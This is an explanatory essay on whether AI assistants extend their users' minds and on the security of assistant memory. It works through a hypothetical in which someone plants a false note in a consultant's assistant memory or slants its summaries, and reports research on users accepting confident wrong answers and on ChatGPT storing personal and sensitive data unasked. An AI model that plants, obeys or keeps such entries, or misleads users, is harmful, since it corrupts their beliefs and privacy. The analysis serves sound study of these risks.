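# Security and consent when human thinking runs partly on AI assistants

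## What does it mean for thinking to run partly on an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The company that trains or runs the model is called the provider. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which 21% of American workers reported in late 2025 that AI did at least some of their work, and 31% of adults reported interacting with AI several times a day.

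People use AI assistants to do some of their thinking. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a notebook, to do part of a mental task. People have done it for as long as they have had writing. Unlike a diary, an assistant keeps records about its user, composes its own text and runs on machines that a company controls. Anyone who can alter those records, bias the answers or read what the assistant stores therefore gains some power over the user's thinking. How to describe that power depends on whether the assistant is part of the user's mind or a tool that the mind relies on. Philosophers have debated that question since 1998, when the example was a paper notebook.

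### A consultant and her assistant

Suppose a self-employed management consultant dictates a diary entry to her AI assistant every evening. She also gives it notes from client meetings and drafts of half-worked-out recommendations, along with her doubts about them. In the morning she asks it what needs her attention, and before a call she asks what the client said about budgets in the spring.

A person whose thinking runs partly on an AI assistant has handed over some remembering, some reasoning and some of the work of deciding what to look at. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) gives a longer list of abilities that AI might extend, drawn from psychology, research on animal cognition and AI textbooks. Under memory, it lists reminders and tags that link an experience to the people and ideas connected with it. Under attention, it describes a possible system that models a person's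 goals well enough to point out what she would otherwise miss. The list also includes planning the day, rewriting difficult texts, answering email, estimating risks and anticipating what other people will do. Much of this was a forecast in 2019, but a current assistant with access to someone's calendar, files and inbox does a good deal of it.

The same request can leave more or less of the work with the person. *Doom Researching* (2026) distinguishes augmentation, in which a tool extends what a researcher can do while preserving her own capacity, from substitution, in which the tool does what she would otherwise have done and her capacity goes unused. *The collaboration code*, a study of millions of conversations about job tasks, describes a similar split between people who let the model reason at length by itself and people who steer it turn by turn. People used the long-reasoning mode less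 in the kinds of task where they steered more, though this may partly reflect what technical work demands. The consultant does both when she argues with the assistant over a pricing model for an hour, then accepts its account of a meeting she has forgotten.

### Otto's notebook

The extended mind thesis is the claim that an external object can be a literal part of a person's mind when it plays the right role in that person's thinking. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues for it with an example from the computer game Tetris, in which a player fits falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape in the imagination takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen by pressing a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time needed to select the button, and experiments by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had shown that players often press the button to find out whether a shape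 will fit. A future player might have a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Rotating a shape with the implant seems to be thinking, and the computation has the same structure as the button's. Clark and Chalmers concluded that a process outside the head counts as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head, which philosophers call the parity principle.

Their better-known case concerns beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in the notebook, and goes. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed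 this before he opened the notebook, because the entry played the same role for him as Inga's memory did for her.

Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto had a belief about the street before he looked up the address. One could object that he believed only that the address was in his notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read it. But nobody explains Inga's trip by citing her beliefs about her own memory, and Otto uses his notebook so constantly and routinely that his trip doesn't need that kind of explanation either. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin, identical to Otto inside the skin, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. On this argument, the two men have different beliefs, though they differ only in what is written in their notebooks. The philosopher Brie Gertler, a critic, considers this claim about particular beliefs the more contentious half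 of the case.

Most notebooks would not qualify as part of their owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers identified four features of Otto's situation: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can get the information easily, he automatically endorses what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time, which is why it is there. They thought the fourth was debatable, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Later writers call the other three (constant use, easy access and automatic belief) the trust-and-glue conditions. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark applied them to other cases. A book in a home library fails. A phone with access to Google also fails, because its owner does not automatically believe what a search returns.

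### A stricter test, and the rival view

Clark and Chalmers also described person and tool as a coupled system, in which influence runs both ways, every part plays an active causal role, and removing the tool lowers performance as removing part of the brain would. The philosopher Orestis Palermos has turned coupling into a stricter test. The feedback between person and device must be mutual and continuous, so that nobody can divide the result into the person's contribution and the device's. Otto's notebook does badly on this test because nothing happens to the page between his writing on it on Monday and reading it on Thursday. The Tetris player who presses the button while watching the shape turn does better.

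Defenders of the embedded view hold that external objects influence thinking, sometimes heavily, but are never part of the mind. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, by Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, describes their disagreement with extended theorists as one over whether such objects are causes or constituents of thinking. Embedded theorists think Otto's notebook affects his mind from outside, while extended theorists think it is part of his mind, as his neurons are.

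Two further critics, Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, gave two reasons for thinking that human cognition happens only inside the skull. They argued first that ink marks have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replied that someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is plainly thinking, even though what the overlaps stand for is a convention. The critics also argued that biological memory shows regularities that notebooks and card files do not share, such as better recall for the first and last items of a list, so no single science could cover both. Clark suspected that processes within the brain differ from one another about as much as they differ from a notebook, and that what counts is the role information plays in guiding someone's reasoning. His suspicion depends on future findings in neuroscience, and a defender of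 the embedded view need not share it.

Some extended-mind theorists have since stopped requiring that a tool work like the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that under this "second wave" view, a tool can extend the mind by complementing the brain, as long as the process arises from the interaction between person and tool and would not be the same without the tool. The case for counting assistants as part of the mind relies on this looser condition, because much of what they do has no counterpart in the brain.

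### How an assistant fares

An assistant does well on access. It is on the consultant's phone, and she rarely prepares for a meeting without it. Short interruptions don't count against it, since Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower and Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps. Constancy is more doubtful. An outage resembles sleep, but Otto's case has no equivalent to a provider replacing one model with another. Even if the consultant's diary entries stay the same, the new model may select different ones in answer to the same question, or summarize them with a different emphasis.

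A second difference is that Otto wrote every line in his notebook, while an assistant writes some of its own entries. It summarizes a long conversation in a remark such as "prefers cautious suppliers" and uses that remark in later conversations. The consultant may never have seen the remark, let alone endorsed it.

The consultant may not have asked for it either. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, met this problem when they built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy from a database of 58 of his publications. When a question arrives, a separate program converts it into numbers, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the model's input. Smart and colleagues concluded that the database does not extend the model as the notebook extends Otto, because Otto chooses to open his notebook, while Digital Andy gets whatever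 the program supplies. They were asking about a model's memory, not a user's, but the consultant is in a similar position whenever software picks which of her old notes to bring into a conversation.

Automatic belief is the hardest condition to meet, because believing an assistant automatically would often be a mistake. Margondai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models, asked how sure they were, mostly gave figures between 80% and 100% whether or not they were right. Models have become far more accurate since then, but automatic belief is still risky wherever a wrong answer reads just like a right one. Margondai and colleagues conclude that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". Oddly, a careless user who believes whatever appears on the screen does meet the trust condition, so her assistant is a better candidate for being part of her mind than a careful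 user's is. Clark and Chalmers allowed for nearly the same case in 1998, when they wrote that the internet would probably fail their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

Some of what an assistant provides has a stronger claim than the rest to be part of the user's thinking. Diary entries returned word for word are close to Otto's notebook, because the consultant wrote them and has no more reason to doubt them than Otto has to doubt his notes. Clark and Chalmers thought certain files on a computer might also qualify. A summary that the assistant composed last month is a weaker case, and a fresh recommendation is weaker still, because it looks more like advice from a colleague.

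Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view of generative AI as a whole, placing it closer to social cognition than to the notebook, though not equivalent to either. They argue that the trust-and-glue conditions assume a passive resource. The less someone notices a pencil as she uses it, the more fully it follows her intentions. They contrast this with a smart racket that adjusts a player's movements to improve her game. The racket anticipates her stroke and alters it to an extent she does not fully notice, so her feeling of flow is no longer evidence that she is in control.

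The same point complicates the feedback test, on which an assistant otherwise does better than any notebook. The consultant's questions and the assistant's answers shape each other, but whether the loop is continuous depends on how she works. Someone who edits a sentence while the software proposes the rest of it is in a tight loop, while someone who sends a question and reads the answer after lunch is exchanging whole messages. Because the assistant generates content, a tight loop also gives it more chances to shape the result, so close coupling can mean less authorship for the human.

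The embedded view places an assistant outside the consultant's mind however much she relies on it, so there is no test for the assistant to pass or fail. This view fits most of what an assistant does, but there is a good case that the extended view fits a narrower part, the stored words that she wrote, uses daily and trusts for good reason. She depends on the assistant either way. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about external tools in general: a person's agency depends on them whether they partly constitute her cognition or merely influence it.

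### AI extenders

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as something external, physical or virtual, that is coupled to a person to enable or improve her cognition, and whose benefit ends when it is gone. An AI extender is one that uses AI. The definition excludes drugs, which act inside the brain, and lessons learned, which stay with the learner. It also excludes outsourcing, such as sending a novel to a translation program and collecting the result. Working through the novel with the program, giving it the easy sentences and correcting its mistakes, counts as extension and can produce a better translation than either the person or the program would alone.

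The notation A[E] means a person A extended by a tool E, while A + E means a team of two. To count as an extender, E must lack autonomy. This condition matters more now than it did in 2019, because assistants can now work unsupervised for hours. An assistant doing a research task that way is no longer part of A[E], even if it was extending the same user that morning.

Telakivi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and does not question it while things seem to go well. She is very good at getting around the city, but without the app she would have almost no navigation skill. The definition does not require her to believe the app automatically, which is why Margondai and colleagues prefer it to the trust-and-glue conditions.

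In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark describes humans as naturally inclined to build hybrid thinking systems that include non-biological resources, and argues that recognizing this should change how people think about the threats and promises of the coming age. *Doom Researching* also credits him with the idea of extended cognitive hygiene, meaning the critical practices needed for delegated thinking to contribute to a person's own thinking without degrading it. This idea fits poorly with Clark and Chalmers's older theory, in which Otto relies on his notebook without vetting it. A user who has to keep vetting her assistant is less closely tied to it than Otto is to his notebook.

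### What could happen to her

Computer security has standard terms for the properties a store of information can lose. Integrity means nobody has changed the information without authority. Confidentiality means only people entitled to read it can. Availability means its users can get it when they need it.

Suppose the consultant is helping a hospital group choose between two suppliers, and someone plants a false note in her assistant's memory saying that the client ruled out the cheaper supplier in March. Weeks later she asks where things stand. The assistant returns the note along with a dozen true ones, and she drops the cheaper bid from her draft. This is a failure of integrity, and it revives a question that Clark and Chalmers raised and left open, whether Otto believes what someone else has written in his notebook. The three trust-and-glue conditions suggest that he does, but the requirement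 of past endorsement suggests otherwise.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that outside stores sit in a shared space where others can sabotage them, so people guard against deception there in ways that information moving within the brain does not require. Clark replied that people often take no such precautions, and that if Otto noticed someone meddling and grew wary, the notebook would then cease to be part of his mind. On this account, the notebook remains part of his mind if it contains a planted note that nobody discovers. Clark added that if Otto does not worry about forged entries, the notebook may be as secure as it needs to be. That is a poor guide for software, because the consultant can be calm out of habit without knowing who can write to her assistant's memory.

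Her summaries could also be slanted while her records stay unchanged. Each week, the assistant's comparison of the bids could open with one supplier's delays and mention the other's near the end. An audit of her files would find nothing wrong, so integrity has to cover what the assistant produces from the records as well as the records.

Someone could also read the consultant's notes without her permission. Because this breach of confidentiality changes nothing in her notes or her answers, she may not notice it for years. Clowes and colleagues imagine an "Accessible Otto" whose notebook has moved to an online store, where a company, a hacker or a government body could follow his entries remotely. The consultant's store would reveal more than the address in Otto's notebook, because it holds her unfinished recommendations and her doubts about them.

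Availability is about losing access to the assistant, whether through an outage, a closed account or a subscription the user can no longer afford. According to New Scientist, Clark worries that people who extend themselves into generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services go down. Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[∅] for the user without her extender, and their definition allows for her to be worse off than before she had the tool, if her own skill has declined in the meantime. The evidence on such decline is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report an observational study of 19 endoscopists whose detection rate for precancerous growths, in procedures done without AI, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI assistance became routine, although the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. They contrast it with a meta-analysis of 57 studies and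 more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither result comes from people using an assistant that keeps their diary and drafts their decisions.

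## How much thinking do people hand over, and do they check the answers?

The planted note about the cheaper supplier causes harm because the consultant believes it. If she had opened the minutes of the March meeting before cutting the bid, she would have lost only ten minutes. The harm a corrupted assistant can do therefore depends on what its user leaves to it and how often she checks its answers.

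*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. It contrasts this with offloading, in which a person delegates part of a job but keeps thinking about it. For example, someone who multiplies on a calculator still decides what to multiply and may notice when the result is absurd.

People who worry about AI's effect on thinking usually make three claims together: that people hand over more of their thinking than before, that they fail to check the answers, and that their own abilities decline. One of these can be true without the others. A person can delegate a great deal and check all of it, or check nothing and lose no skill because she never had it. There is good evidence, at least in experiments, that people fail to check, but the evidence that ability declines is weaker, and the best of it concerns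 students.

### What people hand over

AI use has grown. In the Pew surveys that Margondai and colleagues cite, the share of American workers who do some of their work with AI rose by five percentage points in a year. They also cite a national survey in which 39.4% of adults under 65 reported using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, nearly double the figure for the personal computer three years after its introduction. But these surveys don't measure how much thinking users hand over. Someone who asks ChatGPT what she used to ask a search engine may be handing over no more than before.

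In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, Claude's provider. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions go against those values. In one of the paper's examples, someone who cares about a local forest but has no time asks an AI to draft a comment for a public consultation. If they send a draft that misstates their position, their action goes against their values, even though their beliefs and value judgments are intact.

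Chat logs rarely reveal what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could lead there. A language model rated each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
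|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases, such as an assistant confirming delusions about surveillance, are rare, though a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day involving beliefs alone. Moderate cases matter more for exposure. In nearly one conversation in a hundred, the user reached the moderate level for actions, which means regularly handing over significant decisions or repeatedly asking what to do. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle reached at least the moderate level on one of the three measures, compared with under 1% for software development and, in Anthropic's breakdown, about 1.2% for business and finance. The consultant is therefore more likely to hand over a judgment when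 she asks about a quarrel with her business partner than when she asks about a bid.

These rates are rough. The model's ratings came within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-step scale. Sharma and colleagues also saw only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user asked a friend afterwards or spread her decisions over many short chats. Delegating a decision is also not harmful in itself. They compare it to following a doctor's advice, which gives the doctor power over the patient but harms the patient only if the doctor misuses that power or makes a mistake.

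In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. People may have started delegating more or become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started rating conversations.

### Whether they check

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to an assistant, a version of ChatGPT built into the survey, could choose whether to consult it. Hidden instructions made it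 give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, always with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants who had the assistant opened it on a little over half of the questions. When they opened it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People without the assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

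The 79.8% figure needs care because many of those who followed the assistant's faulty answers would have erred without it. Those answers were the mistakes that the questions invite, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Agreeing with a wrong answer also does not prove that someone gave it no thought. The drop in accuracy of 14 percentage points below the unaided group is a cleaner measure, because it reflects people who would otherwise have been right.

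The set-up also resembles an attack on an assistant. Someone other than the user controlled the answers through instructions the user could not see, and nothing in the way the wrong answers were presented showed that they were wrong. Participants with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

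Time pressure made people less accurate. In the second experiment, among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on the questions where it was faulty was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with a limit of 30 seconds per question. In the third experiment, the researchers tried to make some participants more careful by giving them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. But regular users of the assistant still got only 40.6% right where it was faulty, while participants in the same condition got 64.2% right on a question they had to answer alone.

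The experiment offered the money and the feedback together, so it cannot show which of them helped. This matters for the consultant, who has plenty of money at stake and almost no feedback. If she recommends the more expensive supplier, the hospital group buys from it, and nobody learns that the client had not ruled out the cheaper one.

Across the three experiments, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with its mistakes, and those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. But each participant used the assistant in only one session, on puzzles with one right answer that a patient person could work out. Much of what people ask a personal assistant can't be worked out by reasoning. The consultant, for example, can't deduce whether her client ruled out a supplier in March. She would have to check another record, which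 she may no longer keep.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them money. In one of its studies, 310 Americans answered six questions, any of which they could decline, and a randomly chosen group could consult an AI. Someone who would have said "I don't know" might then have looked for the answer, but a plausible answer from an AI gives her less reason to.

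Workplace evidence agrees with the experiments. In a survey that Margondai and colleagues summarize, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 real uses of generative AI from 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. However, people who give a task little thought are poorly placed to judge how much thought they gave it, and confident workers may also have brought the AI easier tasks. The survey alone would be weak evidence, but the experiments found the same link between trust and acceptance using answers that the researchers could score.

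Ratings in the conversation study suggest that people who fail to check an answer often don't notice later that something was wrong. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it, typically after sending a partner or relative a message it had drafted. But it stayed above average when a user showed signs of having taken on a false belief. Sharma and colleagues infer that users' beliefs can be distorted in this way without their noticing. The result is only suggestive, because the people who rate conversations are a self-selected group and each rating covers a whole conversation. If it holds, a provider that relied on satisfaction scores to detect problems would miss users whose assistants were telling them false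 things.

The experiments show that many people accept a confident wrong answer from an assistant they are free to ignore. None of this research shows that people check less than they used to, because Shaw and Nave saw each participant once, and Lee and colleagues asked about current habits. Newspaper readers and patients accepted plenty without checking before there were chatbots.

### Whether unaided ability declines

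The strongest sign of declining ability comes from mathematics teaching. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they retained. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had sped up narrow mathematical tasks without such a loss. The effect varied with students' age and whether they were supervised. *PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a self-reflection tool, appears to describe the same research. It reports an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with tutoring software over ten years, in which study time on the problems AI could solve fell sharply after ChatGPT's release and students later did worse on questions they answered under supervision.

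Supervised questions measure what students can do alone, which most research on this subject does not. But the research that uses them compares periods before and after ChatGPT's release, and other things changed in those years. It also concerns people who were still learning. Evidence about students who never acquire a skill applies only loosely to a consultant who has had it for twenty years.

The study that drew the most attention, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab, is much smaller. It had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The more outside help people had, the less closely activity in different parts of their brains was linked. ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote from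 what they had just written. Kosmyna and colleagues coined the term "cognitive debt" for this reduced engagement. In the last session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it and remained less engaged, but as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes, only 18 participants were left by then.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object to the study's small sample, EEG methods, inconsistent reporting and limited transparency. They think some of the results should be read more conservatively. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most, and cite a second comment, by Kohrs and colleagues, that documents problems in the analysis.

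That seems right for the claim about lasting effects, which rests on the 18 people. Weaker connectivity during assisted writing is also hard to interpret as damage, since a brain might be less active when it has less to do. The finding about quotation is simpler and more useful here. People remembered little of the text a machine had composed for them, and someone who can't recall what her own report said is less likely to notice if somebody later changes it.

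Other results are even harder to interpret. Both *PAUSE* and Margondai and colleagues cite Gerlich (2025), a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI did worse on critical thinking, most of all among the young. The data are correlational, so AI may weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike thinking critically may use more AI. Besides the change in patients, there is another reason to doubt that the 19 endoscopists' detection rates fell because they lost skill. Two related outcomes, the number of growths found per examination and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

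Aviation has the longest record with automation. Margondai and colleagues cite 2014 research in which pilots who used cockpit automation largely kept their manual flying skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If AI assistants have a similar effect, the skills most at risk are those people need to notice that an assistant has gone wrong. No study described here has tested this in people who use an AI assistant every day.

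### The case for offloading

Alarm about new tools for thinking has a poor record. Plato condemned writing because he thought it would weaken memory, but few people now think literacy made humanity stupider. Teachers raised similar fears about calculators, but Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. A famous 2011 experiment seemed to show that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, but parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate.

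Skills can also lapse without much loss. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. She still knows where she is and can get where she wants to go. The consultant who no longer writes up her own meetings may spend the evening on the recommendation instead, and her clients are probably better off.

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that accepting answers without checking can be sensible. In their study, participants using an assistant that was wrong about half the time averaged around 51% correct, compared with 46% for people working alone. If reliance stayed the same, an assistant would need to be right on only about 36% of such questions for its users to do as well as people working alone. Today's assistants do far better than that. Checking can also introduce errors, because people sometimes override an assistant when it is right. Participants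 in the first experiment rejected about 7% of its correct answers.

The usual reply is that generative AI is a new kind of tool because it can compose thoughts, while earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left the composing to people. Margondai and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis with early and limited support. The mathematics results are some evidence for it, since calculators and search engines did not have the same effect in mathematics.

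For security, though, a stronger reply is that the argument from averages assumes errors fall more or less at random, while someone who tampers with an assistant can choose which answers to falsify. This holds even if nobody's skills decline. A calculator gives everyone the same answer to the same sum, so people would soon notice a faulty model, and hardly anyone stands to gain from rigging one. An assistant writes an answer for one person, from records that nobody else sees, so other people are less likely to notice a false one. Someone who tampered with the consultant's assistant could falsify only its answer about the supplier, and she would still be right to trust it 999 times out of 1,000.

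### When trust is the weak point

This is a problem for the idea that an assistant could be part of someone's mind, because one of the trust-and-glue conditions is that the user believes it automatically, and a user who does that doesn't check its answers. As an assistant's record improves, automatic belief becomes more reasonable and the case for counting the assistant as part of its user's mind gets stronger, but a false entry is also likely to survive longer. Margondai and colleagues describe automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail.

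Inga rarely checks her memory of the museum's address either, and it could be wrong, but no one else can rewrite it. The consultant could make herself somewhat safer by verifying everything her assistant tells her, but she would lose most of the time it saves. If she is going to believe the assistant as readily as Inga believes her own memory, she needs to know what it stores about her and who can change it.

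## What do assistants remember about their users, and who decides?

An assistant's memory of the consultant is a store of information about her, kept separately from the language model. The model itself, which millions of people use, doesn't learn about her as she talks to it, so without the store it would start every conversation with no information about her. The provider's software selects most of what goes into the store and feeds it into her later conversations. She can usually correct the stored information afterwards, but some products show her only a summary.

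### How a remark becomes a memory

Suppose the consultant was drafting an email and mentioned that the hospital group's finance director disliked long contracts. In ChatGPT's original memory system, the model read her message and judged whether anything in it would be useful later. If so, it sent a sentence such as "User's client prefers short contracts" to a small program called the "bio" tool, which added it to her account. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced these steps in records that ChatGPT users exported.

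In May she asks how to structure the deal. Software retrieves the stored sentence and adds it to the model's input along with her question, and the model reads both as text. Software can include a short list of entries in full, but it has to select from a long history with a search like the one that picked passages for Digital Andy. Claude can search a paying user's past chats this way. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the search appears as a visible step in the conversation.

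She was talking about one director, but the stored sentence is about the client. In May, the model can't detect this error unless the software also retrieves the original conversation. For the same reason, a sentence that someone else planted can look exactly like one drawn from her own remarks.

Stored details can also affect which evidence the consultant sees. ChatGPT may use them to word a web search, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. A restaurant search improves if it takes account of the user's diet. But if an entry wrongly records that the hospital group ruled out the cheaper supplier, a search that relies on it could leave out that supplier's latest prices, which might have made her doubt the entry.

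### From saved notes to dreaming

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024 as a list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the current system, describes the old list as dependent on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The entries also went stale, so someone who had mentioned being in Singapore might still get recommendations for restaurants there after flying home.

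In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as the saved list. A background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, selected details from a user's chat history to carry forward. It could pick these up from ordinary conversation, so the user no longer had to point them out. OpenAI kept the saved list because this first version did not work well enough on its own.

The version OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026 no longer depends on the list. It combines information from many conversations and revises the result over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on her files and connected apps such as Gmail. American Plus and Pro subscribers got the new system first. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which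 made it practical to include them in the following weeks.

Otto's notebook stays the same unless someone writes in it, but ChatGPT can rewrite an entry while its user is asleep. For example, once the date of a planned trip has passed, it might change the entry to say that the user went. That helps if she did go, but if the trip fell through and she never mentioned it, an update based on the date alone would be false. Rewriting also makes tampering harder to notice, because a user can no longer treat a changed entry as a sign that something is wrong.

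Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results for the 2025 and 2026 versions. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Long-term accuracy, meaning whether answers stay current as time passes, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite these large gains, the 2026 version still failed about a quarter of the time-sensitive tests. The tests also measure only how well ChatGPT uses what it knows about someone, not how often it stores something false or something the user would rather it had not kept.

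### What the user can see

Users could read each saved entry in the old list. The new system gives them a memory summary, an overview of subjects such as their work, hobbies and travel. They can correct a passage, add information or tell ChatGPT when to bring up a topic. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary is incomplete and may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI does not explain there what makes a detail unsuitable.

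Users can also check the Sources list below some answers, which shows past chats, files or emails that contributed to the answer, though OpenAI warns that this list may be incomplete too. They can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the reply is generated text and isn't guaranteed to cover everything.

Incompleteness matters more now that the system makes inferences about users. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that people can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they once stated, while a wrong assumption about them is harder to see and can shape every later answer. The consultant would notice if the summary put her in the wrong city, but she might read "prefers cautious suppliers" repeatedly without objecting, because it is vague enough to be partly true.

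Some users preferred the list of saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one person says they used saved memories to configure ChatGPT and calls the change "really disruptive". OpenAI lets users return to the old system where the option is available. It also says some plans offer version history for saved memories, but doesn't mention it for the new summary.

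### What ChatGPT had stored about real users

Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The participants had requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people.

ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers searched the message before each entry for terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found them in only 84 cases. This search would miss requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the true share may be somewhat lower, but it would take a great many missed requests to change the overall finding. The result also fits poorly with OpenAI's later description of the old system as relying on strong cues, although OpenAI did warn in its documentation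 at the time that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked.

Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28% of the entries. Data in the categories that the law gives extra protection, such as health and religion, appeared in only 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's documentation said that it had trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

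The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the entries. They defined this broadly, counting any mention of what a person wants, intends, believes or feels. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes everyday preferences. "Prefers cautious suppliers" would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, and one example in the paper records a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Even an everyday preference is useful to someone who wants to influence the consultant, because it suggests which arguments she will find persuasive.

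Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as grounded in what users had said, based on how many words matched. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, which included memories that ChatGPT had saved earlier. The figure was 47% when the researchers compared memories only with the message that triggered them. Matching words is a weak test of accuracy, since "the client has ruled out the cheaper supplier" and "the client has not ruled out the cheaper supplier" differ by one word.

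A second test is more informative because it compared meaning. GPT-4o rated 77% of the entries as direct statements or paraphrases of what users had said, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some low-rated entries probably came from uploaded files, which GPT-4o did not have access to. Others were guesses by ChatGPT. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana, which is likely but isn't what the user said.

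The researchers suspect that earlier memories influence later ones, because entries matched the user's history better once the comparison included old memories. If so, one false entry could lead to others, and each would seem to support the rest.

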